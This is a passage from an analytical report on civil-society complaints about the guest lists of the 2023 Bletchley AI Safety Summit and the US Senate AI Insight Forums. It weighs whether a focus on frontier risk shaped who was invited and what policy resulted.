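The TUC, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group also planned to speak at the AI and Society Forum in London on 31 October, as Cantwell-Corn announced in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*.

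The People's AI Summit, held in London on 30 October, was more hostile. Its main organiser was The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation concerned with democracy, data rights and disinformation. Clara Maguire, the director of The Citizens, said in its *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* that the official summit looked "years into the future" while ignoring the harm AI was doing now. She also opposed giving large technology companies a forum to report to world leaders on their own voluntary commitments.

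The organisers wanted governments to break up AI monopolies, put privacy and safety first in regulation, and aggressively police discrimination. They also wanted the big platforms to take emergency measures against AI-generated election disinformation. None of these demands was for a place at Bletchley. But Schaake, who supported the event and later attended the official summit, called for a wider range of experts and affected people to be heard.

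Some supporters described present harms in catastrophic terms. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa said that AI already posed "existential threats", meaning threats to democracy in the 2024 elections. If the term is used that way, the disagreement with the summit was about which dangers count as existential.

The organisers also circulated an analysis of the official guests. They said the guests included people with business conflicts of interest and followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on catastrophic AI risk. The government's guest list is dated the following day, so whoever wrote the analysis probably did not have the full official record.

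### The American rights groups

The Americans, by contrast, still had time to influence Schumer's forums, because by October he had held only one of the nine.

On 17 October Human Rights Watch and 86 other human rights and civil rights organisations wrote to every member of Congress. The full text is in Human Rights Watch's *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights* (2023). The signatories welcomed "the inclusion of some key civil society representatives" in the first forum, and said they hoped and expected that later forums, hearings and laws would draw on the expertise of civil society and of the communities most affected. Citing the letter simply as a protest against exclusion would be misleading, because it asked Congress to build on inclusion that had already begun.

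Most of the letter was about harm. The groups described hiring software that put up barriers for disabled, older and non-white applicants, and errors that kept people from public benefits. They also raised wrongful arrests, mostly of Black Americans, after false face matches, and the energy and water that large language models use. "The risks posed by AI are not theoretical," they wrote. The groups never mentioned existential risk or blamed it for the choice of guests, though readers may take that line as a criticism of people who worry about extinction.

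But a week later, on the day of the second forum, one of the signatories, the international digital rights group Access Now (2023), complained that the guests included "just a few" civil-society organisations. It named the NAACP, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and asked for more space for human rights organisations at later forums.

The table of forum guests gives a higher number than Access Now does, but it includes think tanks such as Eric Schmidt's, which is not a human rights group. Access Now's count is reasonable if the aim is to count guests who would speak for people AI had harmed.

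Civil society did much better two weeks later, with half of the places at both forums on 8 November. The letters may have helped, but those forums dealt with elections and privacy, which many rights groups work on, and the organisers may have chosen the guests before the complaints arrived. In their roadmap, the four senators of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group restated their general aims for the guest lists but did not respond to particular letters.

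### Workers, artists and small firms

Schumer received another letter on 24 October, from a coalition of workers' and civil-society groups. TechEquity Collaborative (2023) published the text with 24 signatories, although The Hill counted 20 in its article *Schumer urged to prioritize worker rights in AI policy*. The signatories included the AI Now Institute, Public Citizen and Turkopticon, which organises people who do small online tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Only one, the Alphabet Workers Union, was clearly a trade union.

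The letter followed up on questions from September, when eight members of Congress asked nine AI companies how they treated the workers who label data and check the output of AI systems. The coalition thought the companies' answers were inadequate. Computer Weekly contacted all nine companies for its article *US civil society groups demand better conditions for AI workers*. Scale AI confirmed that it had replied to Congress, Microsoft said it had nothing to share, and the other seven did not respond.

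The coalition described Amazon warehouse staff who had to scan and move an item as often as every 11 seconds, and data workers who earned less than the federal minimum wage. Its eight demands included protection for data workers' health and pay, stronger rights to organise and bargain over technology, limits on surveillance, and action against opaque systems that decide whom to hire and fire. It did not ask for a place at the forums or complain about who had one. Part of its message still reached the senators a week later, because the Communications Workers of America, the Alphabet workers' parent union, had a guest at the workforce forum.

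By contrast, a group of artists wanted seats at the coming forum above all. With support from Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free copyright licences, they wrote *An Open Letter from Artists Using Generative AI*, which was published on 7 September with more than 70 initial signatories. The artists noted that most of the guests were from technology companies. The film studios' association and the Writers Guild had places, but no artist who used generative AI did.

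Artists who used generative AI argued that people who worked with the tools every day understood their potential and limits, and that leaving them out would be "a gross oversight". They accepted that companies might use AI to exploit artists, but objected to the charge that their own work was theft. The list of signatories in Creative Commons' *Artists Using Generative AI Demand Seat at Table from US Congress* (2023) later grew to 191 names. Many are pseudonyms, so it is hard to check who signed.

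Opponents of generative AI responded by asking for a seat in Congress's discussions too, so a single seat for "artists" would not have satisfied both groups. Thought for Your Penny's *An Open Letter Against Generative AI*, an undated online form, invited people to sign on behalf of "artists refusing generative AI".

The first complaint was made on behalf of small firms. On 16 June Chamber of Progress (2023), a technology trade group, and two other groups, Engine, which represents start-ups, and the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. They counted eight hearings on AI in three months, with more than two dozen witnesses. Three hearings had included a large listed technology company and one had included OpenAI, but no small AI business had testified that year. They asked Congress to invite small AI businesses to its hearings and briefings.

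These groups were worried about too much regulation. They argued that large companies could easily cope with a federal licensing agency but start-ups might not survive it, and that a pause in AI development would protect firms that already had products. Investors had put an estimated $12.5 billion into generative AI start-ups by early June, nearly three times the total for 2022, so the danger the groups described was from future rules.

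By September the trade group was happy with the guest list for the first forum. Its vice president, Bagchi (2023), praised the list in a letter to Schumer, saying it included both civil society and small businesses. He gave Hugging Face as an example of a small business, but its chief executive had doubted that the list was very representative.

### Seats, agenda or regulation?

The table separates what each group asked for. "Agenda" means a request that officials concentrate on different problems, whoever is in the room.

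| Date (2023) | Authors | Seats | Agenda | Regulation | Blames a focus on catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Chamber of Progress and two allies | For small AI firms | Effects on small firms | Against licensing and a pause | No |
| 7 September | Artists using generative AI | For artists like themselves | No | No specific law | No |
| 17 October | 87 US rights groups | More for civil society and affected communities | Present harms | Laws that protect rights and hold AI users to account | No |
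| 24 October | Access Now | More for human rights groups | Present harms | Protection of rights, especially on privacy and discrimination | No |
| 24 October | US workers' coalition | No | Workers' rights | Eight demands on labour and technology | No |
| 30 October | TUC, Connected by Data, Open Rights Group and others | An "equal seat" for affected communities | Present harms | No specific law | Yes |
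| 30 October | People's AI Summit | Wider representation, according to one supporter | Present harms | Four demands, including the break-up of monopolies | Yes |
| 1 November | Civil-society guests at Bletchley | For more groups, especially from outside the Global North | The full range of risks | Enforcement, independent tests, liability and sanctions | Mildly |

All the statements that blame the risk framing come from Britain, and they blame it mainly for the agenda. The letter to Sunak complained about both the focus on remote risks and the choice of guests, but didn't say that one had caused the other. The guests at Bletchley came closer to a causal claim when they warned against treating "a narrow section of the AI industry" as the main experts on AI. They objected to how governments decided who counted as an expert, and that objection would apply equally to a meeting about innovation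 or jobs.

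## Did the choice of guests affect what was decided?

Most of the protesters assumed that different guests would have led to different decisions. One way to test this is to compare what guests asked for with what the meetings produced. This is easier for the Senate, because most forum guests filed written statements that anyone can compare with the senators' conclusions.

### The Senate's roadmap

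The four senators who hosted the Insight Forums, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their policy roadmap on 15 May 2024 as non-binding advice to Senate committees. Their most definite proposal was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence "as soon as possible". They suggested emergency funding to close the gap between current spending and that amount. They also supported more money for military AI but gave no figure.

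On most other subjects, they asked committees to "consider" or "explore" something. They encouraged efforts to consult unions, civil society and employers as companies develop and introduce AI, but did not propose a law requiring this consultation.

They wrote cautiously about bias, acknowledging that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", where a seemingly neutral system harms one group more than others. Schumer had been much blunter six months earlier, when he told the fourth forum that unchecked bias could cause "very real harms", especially to people in marginalised communities (*Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, 2023).

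The difference may be because two Democrats and two Republicans had to agree. "Where vagueness was required to come to an agreement, we embrace vagueness," Todd Young told reporters, according to *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*, a Washington Post report copied by Digital Arizona News.

The law professor Spencer Overton complained that the word "bias" appeared only three times in the senators' AI report, including twice in the appendix (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). Counting words is a crude test, because the senators also wrote that existing civil rights and consumer laws must apply to AI, and that regulators should be able to get the information they need to enforce them.

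On long-term risk, the senators asked committees to consider rules that depend on what an AI system can do, to work out when companies should have to test a model before release, and to define AGI and estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. The introduction to their road map refers to "potential doomsday scenarios" and the appendix to "catastrophic and existential risks". The road map doesn't use the word "extinction", and Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported that it made no mention of extinction risks.

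Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, thought even this was too much, and objected to possible export controls and nuclear-style secrecy rules for powerful AI. But people who feared catastrophe had not won binding rules either, and the Future of Life Institute, whose president Max Tegmark had attended the second forum, had the opposite complaint. *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* warned that companies were still racing to build riskier systems "without meaningful guardrails or oversight".

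### Three requests

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan described the company's Responsible Scaling Policy in his statement for the eighth forum. The policy requires Anthropic to take stricter precautions as its models become capable of greater harm, and to pause training if the precautions fall behind. Kaplan offered such policies as a "prototype and test case" for regulation (*Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, 2023).

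The senators' preference for rules that depend on capabilities resembles this, but they did not mention company scaling policies or a duty to pause. Kaplan did not ask for public money, but Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* separately recommended a $15 million funding increase for AI programmes at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The senators also supported more funding for NIST's AI work, but did not give an amount.

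The Communications Workers of America wanted employers to have a legal duty to bargain with unions over AI. Its president attended the workforce forum, and its secretary-treasurer, Ameenah Salaam, wrote its statement, *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. Salaam cited a survey of nearly 3,000 members in call centres. Most said that automated feedback on their calls made their stress worse, while tools that helped them find information improved their job satisfaction. Salaam concluded that workers needed a say from the earliest stages of design.

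The roadmap contains nothing on collective bargaining or workplace surveillance. Consultation is much weaker than bargaining, since an employer can listen to workers and then do as it likes. The union did better on a smaller request, to protect workers' likenesses. The senators asked committees to consider a law against using a person's image or voice without permission.

Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law asked the elections forum for "new civil rights legislation for a new century and new technology", a request his group published in *Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights President and Executive Director Addresses AI Threats*. The senators instead asked committees to look for gaps in existing law and fill them "as needed". Hewitt compared the result to a treadmill, and his group criticised the senators in *Senate AI Report Does Not Sufficiently Protect Civil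 Rights* for leaving out policing, criminal justice and immigration enforcement.

The company came closest to getting what it wanted, but it also asked for the least, since senators could agree with Kaplan without changing any law. Salaam and Hewitt needed Congress to pass one. These three statements are also a small sample of the many that guests filed.

### Why a match does not prove influence

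A guest may get the decision they wanted because the host already wanted it too, and the host may have invited them for that reason. The host's earlier views would then be a common cause of the invitation and the decision, which could make it look as though the guest had influenced the outcome.

The $32 billion figure shows why it is hard to tell whether the guests affected what was decided. Michigan Public noted that it matched a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence from 2021, two years before the forums. Schumer had also committed to innovation before most of the guests arrived, calling it "our north star for AI" in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks* a week before the second forum. According to the official summary, everyone at that forum supported at least the commission's spending levels. The guests included the NAACP's president and the head of the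 AFL-CIO's technology institute, so the support did not come only from companies.

Eric Schmidt had chaired the commission and Ylli Bajraktari had run its staff, and both were later guests at the 2023 forums. They very probably influenced the figure through the 2021 report rather than through their seats at the forums. Their invitations may have been a result of their influence rather than its source.

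A failed request is just as hard to interpret, because without union guests the senators might have left out even the line about consulting unions. But sending a guest was clearly not enough to secure a policy. In Public Citizen's *Joint Letter to Sen. Schumer and Sen. Rounds on AI Guardrails*, five organisations asked for stronger rights to bargain collectively over AI. Four of them had sent guests to the forums, and the senators still left bargaining out.

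A draft that changed after a meeting would be better evidence of guests' influence, as would distinctive wording that one guest had proposed first. The senators published neither their drafts nor transcripts of the forums.

### The shadow report

Critics of the roadmap were much more certain that the guests had shaped it. On 20 May 2024, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and 52 other organisations and advocates released a "shadow report" (EPIC, 2024). The report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024), argues that an "industry-driven process" had led to an "industry-friendly destination".

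The critics called for enforceable laws in eleven areas, including labour, immigration, competition and climate change. They also wanted more than the 2023 protesters had wanted, writing that a "seat at the table" was no longer enough and that the public interest had to be "in the driver's seat".

They put the technology industry's share of forum participants at 41 per cent, close to the 39 per cent for companies and investors on the official list. But they were wrong to complain that the fourth forum had included no critics of law enforcement technology. One guest, Surya Mattu, had co-written a well-known ProPublica investigation of the risk scores used in American criminal courts.

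Much of their evidence was about lobbying. They reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent about $64 million on lobbying in 2023. Roll Call reported that the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI had nearly tripled that year, from 158 to 460. Lobbying on this scale makes industry influence more plausible but the guest list less important, because companies with so many other ways to reach senators might have got a similar roadmap with fewer invitations.

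Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued that the Insight Forums had worked as "a stalling tactic". The lack of AI legislation is consistent with this, but Congress might well have failed to regulate AI without the forums. It had also held hearings on social media for about five years, with no such forums, and had passed little except a law that could force the sale of TikTok.

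Miller and Hendrix described civil society's reactions as "almost uniformly negative", but some of the guests were more positive. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO called the roadmap an "important start". In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Congress Must Take Broader, Swift Action to Protect People and Communities* (2024), Lisa Rice, who had attended the fourth forum, applauded an "important first step" but wanted more.

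Schumer's spokeswoman answered the criticism in general terms, saying he agreed with the advocates' goals and would work closely with them on legislation. Schumer said he meant the roadmap to inform the committees and never intended it to be legislation itself (Frazier 2024, *The Road to Regulating AI*). He also urged committee chairs to produce bills that would curb bias and protect workers, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*.

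According to Black Enterprise's *Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer Addresses AI’s Impact On Black Americans*, Schumer said in November 2023 that every forum so far had included people from the civil rights and labour communities, and that guests concerned about bias were "involved in crafting legislation". No union guest appears on the official list for the elections forum, held a week before he said this. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who attended the second forum, felt that lawmakers had ignored the problems guests raised.

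### What became of the proposals

Schumer hoped to pass some AI bills by the end of 2024, but his party lost its Senate majority that November. Congress does not appear to have approved anything close to $32 billion a year. One of the roadmap's narrower ideas became law in 2025, when the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

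The senators had also asked for money for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The Future of AI Innovation Act, which the roadmap had cited with approval, had not become law by February 2026, when Young and Senator Maria Cantwell reintroduced it, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The bill would authorise the renamed centre to promote voluntary standards.

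Rights groups and unions were still asking for much the same things in 2025 and 2026. Hewitt and Maya Wiley joined Democrats to promote an AI Civil Rights Act in December 2025, according to TheGrio's *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans and others* (2025). In May 2026 the AFL-CIO's technology institute helped lead a letter from 40 organisations calling for worker protections in federal AI law. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for warning of catastrophe, signed later.

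In June 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House published a draft law that included independent safety audits and whistleblower protections. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that the draft would also override state laws on model development for three years. Randi Weingarten, who was a guest at Schumer's first forum, and Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' leader, called it "a giveaway to the AI industry", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By September, more than two years after the roadmap, Congress was still arguing over the main rules, though Semafor reported growing support in the Senate for a bipartisan AI safety bill.

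### What Bletchley Park produced

The Bletchley Declaration (AI Safety Summit, 2023) covers more than frontier risk. Governments wrote that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" and that countries should protect human rights. They listed fairness, bias and privacy among the issues to address, and warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A rights group could find much of its own language there, but the Declaration created no body to investigate discrimination and gave nobody a right to compensation.

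The practical measures concentrated on advanced models:

| Output | What it added | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Staff and public money to test models and do research | The British government |
| Model-testing agreement | Government tests of new models, before and after release | Governments and nine developers, voluntarily |
| Companies' safety policies | Published accounts of how developers manage risk | The companies, voluntarily |
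| "State of the Science" report | A shared review of what frontier AI can do and its risks | Yoshua Bengio and a team of researchers |

The institute's planned testing also covered problems other than catastrophe, and Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* gives techniques for finding bias in training data as an example. The institute therefore partly met the civil-society guests' request for independent tests, but the summit produced none of the binding rules they wanted.

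The dates suggest that most of the important decisions were made before the Bletchley Park summit, although the outcome appears to favour the developers and safety researchers on the guest list. The AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which predated the invitations, and Sunak announced it on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. According to UK Parliament's record of a ministerial statement, the government had also encouraged companies to publish their safety policies in the weeks before the event.

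Companies may still have had influence during the preparations. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, and Kaplan later wrote that senior British officials had called for other developers to propose similar ones. So Anthropic's proposal may have shaped government policy, although officials may already have wanted something similar. If Anthropic did persuade them, its early contact with the organisers probably mattered more than its place at the summit.

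The testing agreement is the decision most likely to have been influenced by who attended, because the developers were at the smaller second-day meeting where governments announced it. Governments had no law to compel the developers, so the agreement needed their consent. A developer could have weakened it by refusing to take part, whereas an absent union could not have blocked it.

In February 2025 a new British government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would no longer focus on bias.

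## How could a focus on frontier risk have decided the guest lists?

A focus on frontier risk could accompany a guest list without causing it. The focus caused the list if a different focus, with everything else unchanged, would have led to a different list. Suppose Rishi Sunak had called a summit on AI and jobs in 2023, with the same venue, the same 100 or so places and the same contacts in AI companies. If unions would then have taken the places of groups such as the Alignment Research Center, which worked on keeping advanced AI under control, the focus on frontier risk helped to decide who came.

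The focus on frontier risk may not have been the only reason for the TUC's absence, since a larger meeting might also have had room for a union. The focus may also have mattered for some guests and not others. It could explain why the TUC had no place but not why Google had one, because Google would probably have gone to a summit on jobs too. It is also hard to imagine changing only the focus, because a Prime Minister with no interest in extreme risks might not have held a summit at all.

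### Three explanations

| Explanation | How it would work | Likely guests at a summit on AI and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The framing chose the guests | The subject determines who counts as an expert | Unions and labour researchers replace many of the safety groups |
| A common cause produced both | Company access, or a wish for company commitments, leads to both the subject and the guests | Much the same companies, because the government's ties to them are unchanged |
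| The framing merely accompanied the choices | Organisers choose for unrelated reasons, such as party politics or diplomacy | Much the same list |

There is some evidence that the focus on frontier risk and the guest list had a common cause. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Such briefings could have persuaded Sunak to focus on frontier risk and also made the companies obvious guests. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that three leading AI laboratories had agreed that summer to give the government access to their models. If ministers wanted more agreements like this, they also had a reason to make model safety the subject and invite the developers.

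Paddy Lillis, general secretary of the shopworkers' union Usdaw, which signed the letter to Sunak, offered an explanation unrelated to AI. He said it was "no surprise that a Conservative Prime Minister would not engage with trade unions" and that unions had faced the same problem for thirteen years. But he also recalled that unions and employers had devised the furlough scheme with the government during the pandemic, when the Conservatives were in power. Ministers were evidently willing to work with unions when the subject was employment, which fits the idea that the subject of a meeting decides who is invited.

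### From the subject to the guest list

The argument that the framing chose the guests has four steps:

1. Officials define the meeting as being about frontier models.
2. Relevant expertise then means knowledge of those models and their dangers.
3. The few companies that build them qualify, as do the groups that study their extreme risks.
4. Unions and rights groups, which know more about how employers, lenders and the police use AI, do not qualify.

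The UK government (2023) defined the summit's subject in an introduction published on 25 September, five weeks before the guest list. It first defined AI safety broadly, including psychological and economic harm to individuals. A worker wrongly dismissed by an algorithm would fit that definition. It then narrowed the summit's main focus to misuse and loss of control of the most advanced systems. Present harms therefore fell outside the main focus because of the choice to concentrate on the frontier, not because of the word "safety".

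The same document described the guests as those "who have already done thinking in this area". This condition would disadvantage a union that had spent years negotiating over scheduling software but had no reason to study whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence with Clifford, said the department's search for expertise had also "informed our judgments about whom to invite".

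The UK government wrote that frontier safety was "not merely a question for academics and technical experts". But it wrote this to introduce a series of online question sessions, which gave the public a separate way to take part, without any claim to an invitation.

Few companies could qualify for an invitation on the basis of building frontier models. Clifford told MPs that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected developers to invest 10 to 100 times as much in the models due in 2024. The companies able to train at that scale were all in the United States, London or China. One of the summit's five objectives was to identify measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer, which would have been difficult without the developers. There were also few independent specialists. Mian said the department had relied on "quite a small set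 of organisations" for some technical expertise, some of them small themselves.

People who design summits also use the subject to decide whom to invite. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. They thought it fairly easy to choose guests from outside government because the leading AI companies and laboratories were "only a handful". They warned that a wider scope "raises questions about the appropriate participants" and could bring in a much larger group of technology companies. They proposed one track on advanced AI for leading countries and companies, and another on the public interest for a more diverse range of voices. The proposal closely follows the four steps, but it is weaker evidence of what officials were thinking in 2023. Several of the paper's authors also worked for organisations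 that a focus on advanced AI would favour, including Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Ministers came closest to confirming the last step when answering questions in Parliament. Asked about inviting the TUC, Viscount Camrose added that the summit was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights", according to UK Parliament's *Employment* (2023). He said he looked forward to more discussions with unions afterwards.

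A week after the summit, the Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked why the government had excluded the creative industries. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, replied that not everybody could attend because the summit lasted only two days and had concentrated on "a strategic conversation about frontier" AI (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023)). She was talking about artists and publishers, but the same reasoning would cover unions. But the summit's length would have limited the places whatever the subject.

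The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) gives a similar reason for one of the October events, a private roundtable for officials and experts in the humanities and social sciences, held separately from the summit. It says the summit was about frontier safety, so the government was consulting more widely to ensure that "other important issues are also discussed". Participants warned that focusing on speculative, long-term risks could make the public doubt that anyone was dealing with present ones.

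These statements are good evidence that ministers and officials connected the summit's subject with the choice of guests. But most of the ministers' explanations were replies to critics, and saying that the summit was about something else was a convenient answer to groups that hadn't been invited.

The dates also do not show whether the focus on frontier risk decided the guest list. Officials published the scope before the guest list, but by then the organisers had been talking to frontier companies for weeks, and a written answer in July had already mentioned both the technology companies and the most significant risks from new AI. The subject and the main guests were therefore both in place early.

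Records of the organisers' discussions, or a list of everyone they considered, would be better evidence. Nine days before the summit, Byline Times (2023) complained that it was still unclear who would attend. After the summit, in November, an MP asked for the invitation and attendance lists, but the UK government pointed only to its published list of organisations. In the same reply, it described the civil-society guests as having "an important stake in the safe development of frontier AI". A union could easily have met that condition, which is much looser than having already studied the subject. In early 2024 the government said it would publish a more detailed list of attendees, but even a full list of names would not show whom the organisers had turned down.

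### Advisers, fellows and funders

The framing could also have affected the guest lists through the people around the organisers. In autumn 2023 Politico reported that people concerned about catastrophic risk had links to Sunak's circle and to the US Congress.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the report on Congress for Fortune. Open Philanthropy, which also had a place at Bletchley, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who organised the Insight Forums with Chuck Schumer, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Blumenthal had one who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such posts.

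The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs one programme of this kind. It trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find placements of one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy, which had also been an early backer of OpenAI.

The fellows may well have been able to suggest guests, since Schumer thanked the three senators' staffs for their work on the forums. But Lazzaro does not report that any fellow proposed, vetted or chose a guest, and she mentions no fellow in Schumer's own office. She also does not say when Blumenthal's fellow arrived, so it is unclear whether the fellow was there when Blumenthal invited Sam Altman to testify in May. She complains that the fellows were influencing policy, which they could do without any say over invitations.

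The fellows may not all have wanted the same policies. The forum post *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled* ("x-risk-pilled" is slang for convinced of existential risk) describes the programme as a deliberate mixture of fellows who cared about that risk and fellows who simply wanted technology policy to go well. This is one person's impression, and the writer added that some readers had had different experiences with a minority of Horizon people. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that fellows had at times worked on policies that affected the goals of effective altruists.

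Critics of the funding disagree about whom it helps. In the passage Lazzaro quotes, Politico reported fears that a focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from rules "that would tie the hands of tech firms". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who favours light regulation, later argued that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI, according to Fortune (2025). The funder replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks and realise AI's benefits. The money could not easily have both protected and damaged the industry, although different grants could have had different effects.

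In Britain, the link between advisers and invitations is much clearer, because Clifford both advised on frontier AI and helped organise the summit. But fear of catastrophe did not necessarily guide his choices. He told MPs that AI was "not a doom and gloom story" and that he rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks. His background as a technology investor might have led him to favour company guests whatever the subject.

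Funding may have mattered most before anyone drew up a guest list. If officials wanted people who had already studied frontier risk, their options depended partly on who had funded that research. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, "receive outsized resources". Open Philanthropy's grants to groups such as the Center for AI Safety could have increased the number of suitable guests without any grant recipient suggesting a name. This effect would still have depended on the focus on frontier risk, because the same grants would have produced far fewer suitable guests if the government had held a summit on jobs.

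### Guests and absences that the subject does not explain

The UK government's list includes the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute. None of them existed mainly to study extreme risks, so the four steps cannot have worked as a strict rule. AI Now might have passed a loose version of the test, because its criticism of the computing power behind the largest models was about frontier AI. The Algorithmic Justice League's inclusion is harder to explain, since its best-known work was on bias in facial recognition.

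The organisers may have wanted such groups for the roundtable that covered bias. Clifford told MPs that the session on bias and social harms opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. If the summit covered that subject, its focus on frontier risk is a weaker reason for leaving out unions, many of whose members would recognise the problem. The focus on the most powerful systems also did not rule out civil society as a category. In a written answer to the UK Parliament, the government described that focus and then said it looked forward to welcoming civil society representatives.

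The same department later planned a conference on frontier AI safety frameworks with stricter conditions for attendance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) says the organisers had room for 90 people and looked for those with "hands on experience of the technical work" or research under discussion. The organisations listed include about ten whose main concern with AI was catastrophic risk and four rights or present-harms groups (the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla), but no union.

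The two camps were roughly equal in size at Bletchley, so the technical test may have shifted the balance towards safety groups without excluding their critics. The organisers may also have shifted it, since one of them, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is among the ten.

It is more plausible that the focus on frontier risk changed each group's chances of an invitation than that it decided who could come at all. The organisers may also have limited its effect by dividing the places between sectors in advance. If they kept to the roughly equal shares that UKTN reported, a different focus would have changed which groups filled the civil-society places but not the number of places.

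Some absences had other causes. When Scottish MPs complained that the devolved governments had no part in the summit, Donelan answered that AI "is not a devolved matter", a reason that would have applied equally to a summit on AI and jobs. In an October written answer about the Chinese genomics company BGI, the minister Paul Scully wrote that the government had considered national security when choosing invitees, but he did not say whether BGI was invited. Labour's technology spokeswoman, Alex Davies-Jones, accused the government of keeping her party "in the dark" about its plans, according to PoliticsHome. Labour later said in the Commons that it wanted binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful frontier AI, so a lack of interest in the subject is unlikely to explain its absence.

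## Do the differences between the 2023 meetings fit that explanation?

The 2023 meetings had different subjects, so comparing their guest lists gives a rough test of whether the focus on frontier risk affected who was invited. If that focus favoured companies, meetings about catastrophe should have had more company guests and fewer critics than other meetings. If it favoured people who study catastrophe, those people should have taken places from unions and rights groups, while the number of company guests might hardly have changed. The Senate's AI Insight Forums are the best place to start because Chuck Schumer and the same three colleagues hosted all nine.

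### Nine forums with the same hosts

The table below shows the official guest lists as percentages, starting with the forum that had the highest share of company guests. Civil society includes think tanks, so not all of these guests were critics of the industry.

| Forum | Companies and investors | Unions and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Opening forum | 52% | 35% |
| 4: High-impact uses | 50% | 25% |
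| 9: National security | 43% | 38% |
| 7: Transparency and copyright | 42% | 37% |
| 8: Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 41% | 35% |
| 2: Innovation | 38% | 33% |
| 5: Elections and democracy | 28% | 50% |
| 3: Workforce | 27% | 53% |
| 6: Privacy and liability | 19% | 56% |

The forum on catastrophic risk ranked fifth of the nine forums by share of guests from companies, with 41 per cent against 39 per cent for the other eight combined. The opening forum, which had no particular theme, had the highest share, and Miller's estimate of about 60 per cent would put it further ahead. This is evidence against the idea that a focus on catastrophe brings in more company heads.

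The theme may still have affected which companies came. After the opening forum, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a guest at only one other forum, the eighth. Google, Meta and Microsoft had guests at later forums on work, high-impact uses, elections or defence, but none at the eighth. The theme seems to have attracted two laboratories whose leaders had signed the extinction statement, without raising the number of companies.

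The guests also included four critics from outside the industry who were concerned mainly with AI's effects on people now: Janet Haven of Data & Society, the data scientist Renée Cummings, Okezue Bell of Fidutam and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's technology institute. These four slightly outnumbered the three independent guests best known for warning of disaster, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon.

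Unions and civil society made up a much larger share of the guests when the subject was work, elections or privacy, so the subject clearly mattered. But a focus on present harms did not guarantee them a large share. The fourth forum dealt with bias in housing, hiring and finance, among other things, and it had the smallest share of union and civil-society guests of all nine forums. Some of its academic and company guests were critics of the industry, so the discussion was less one-sided than one would expect from the percentages.

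The national security forum, which Miller considered perhaps the least balanced, had yet another focus. Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times in opening remarks of roughly 450 words. Rivalry with China is a good reason to invite arms makers, but it has little to do with losing control of AI.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

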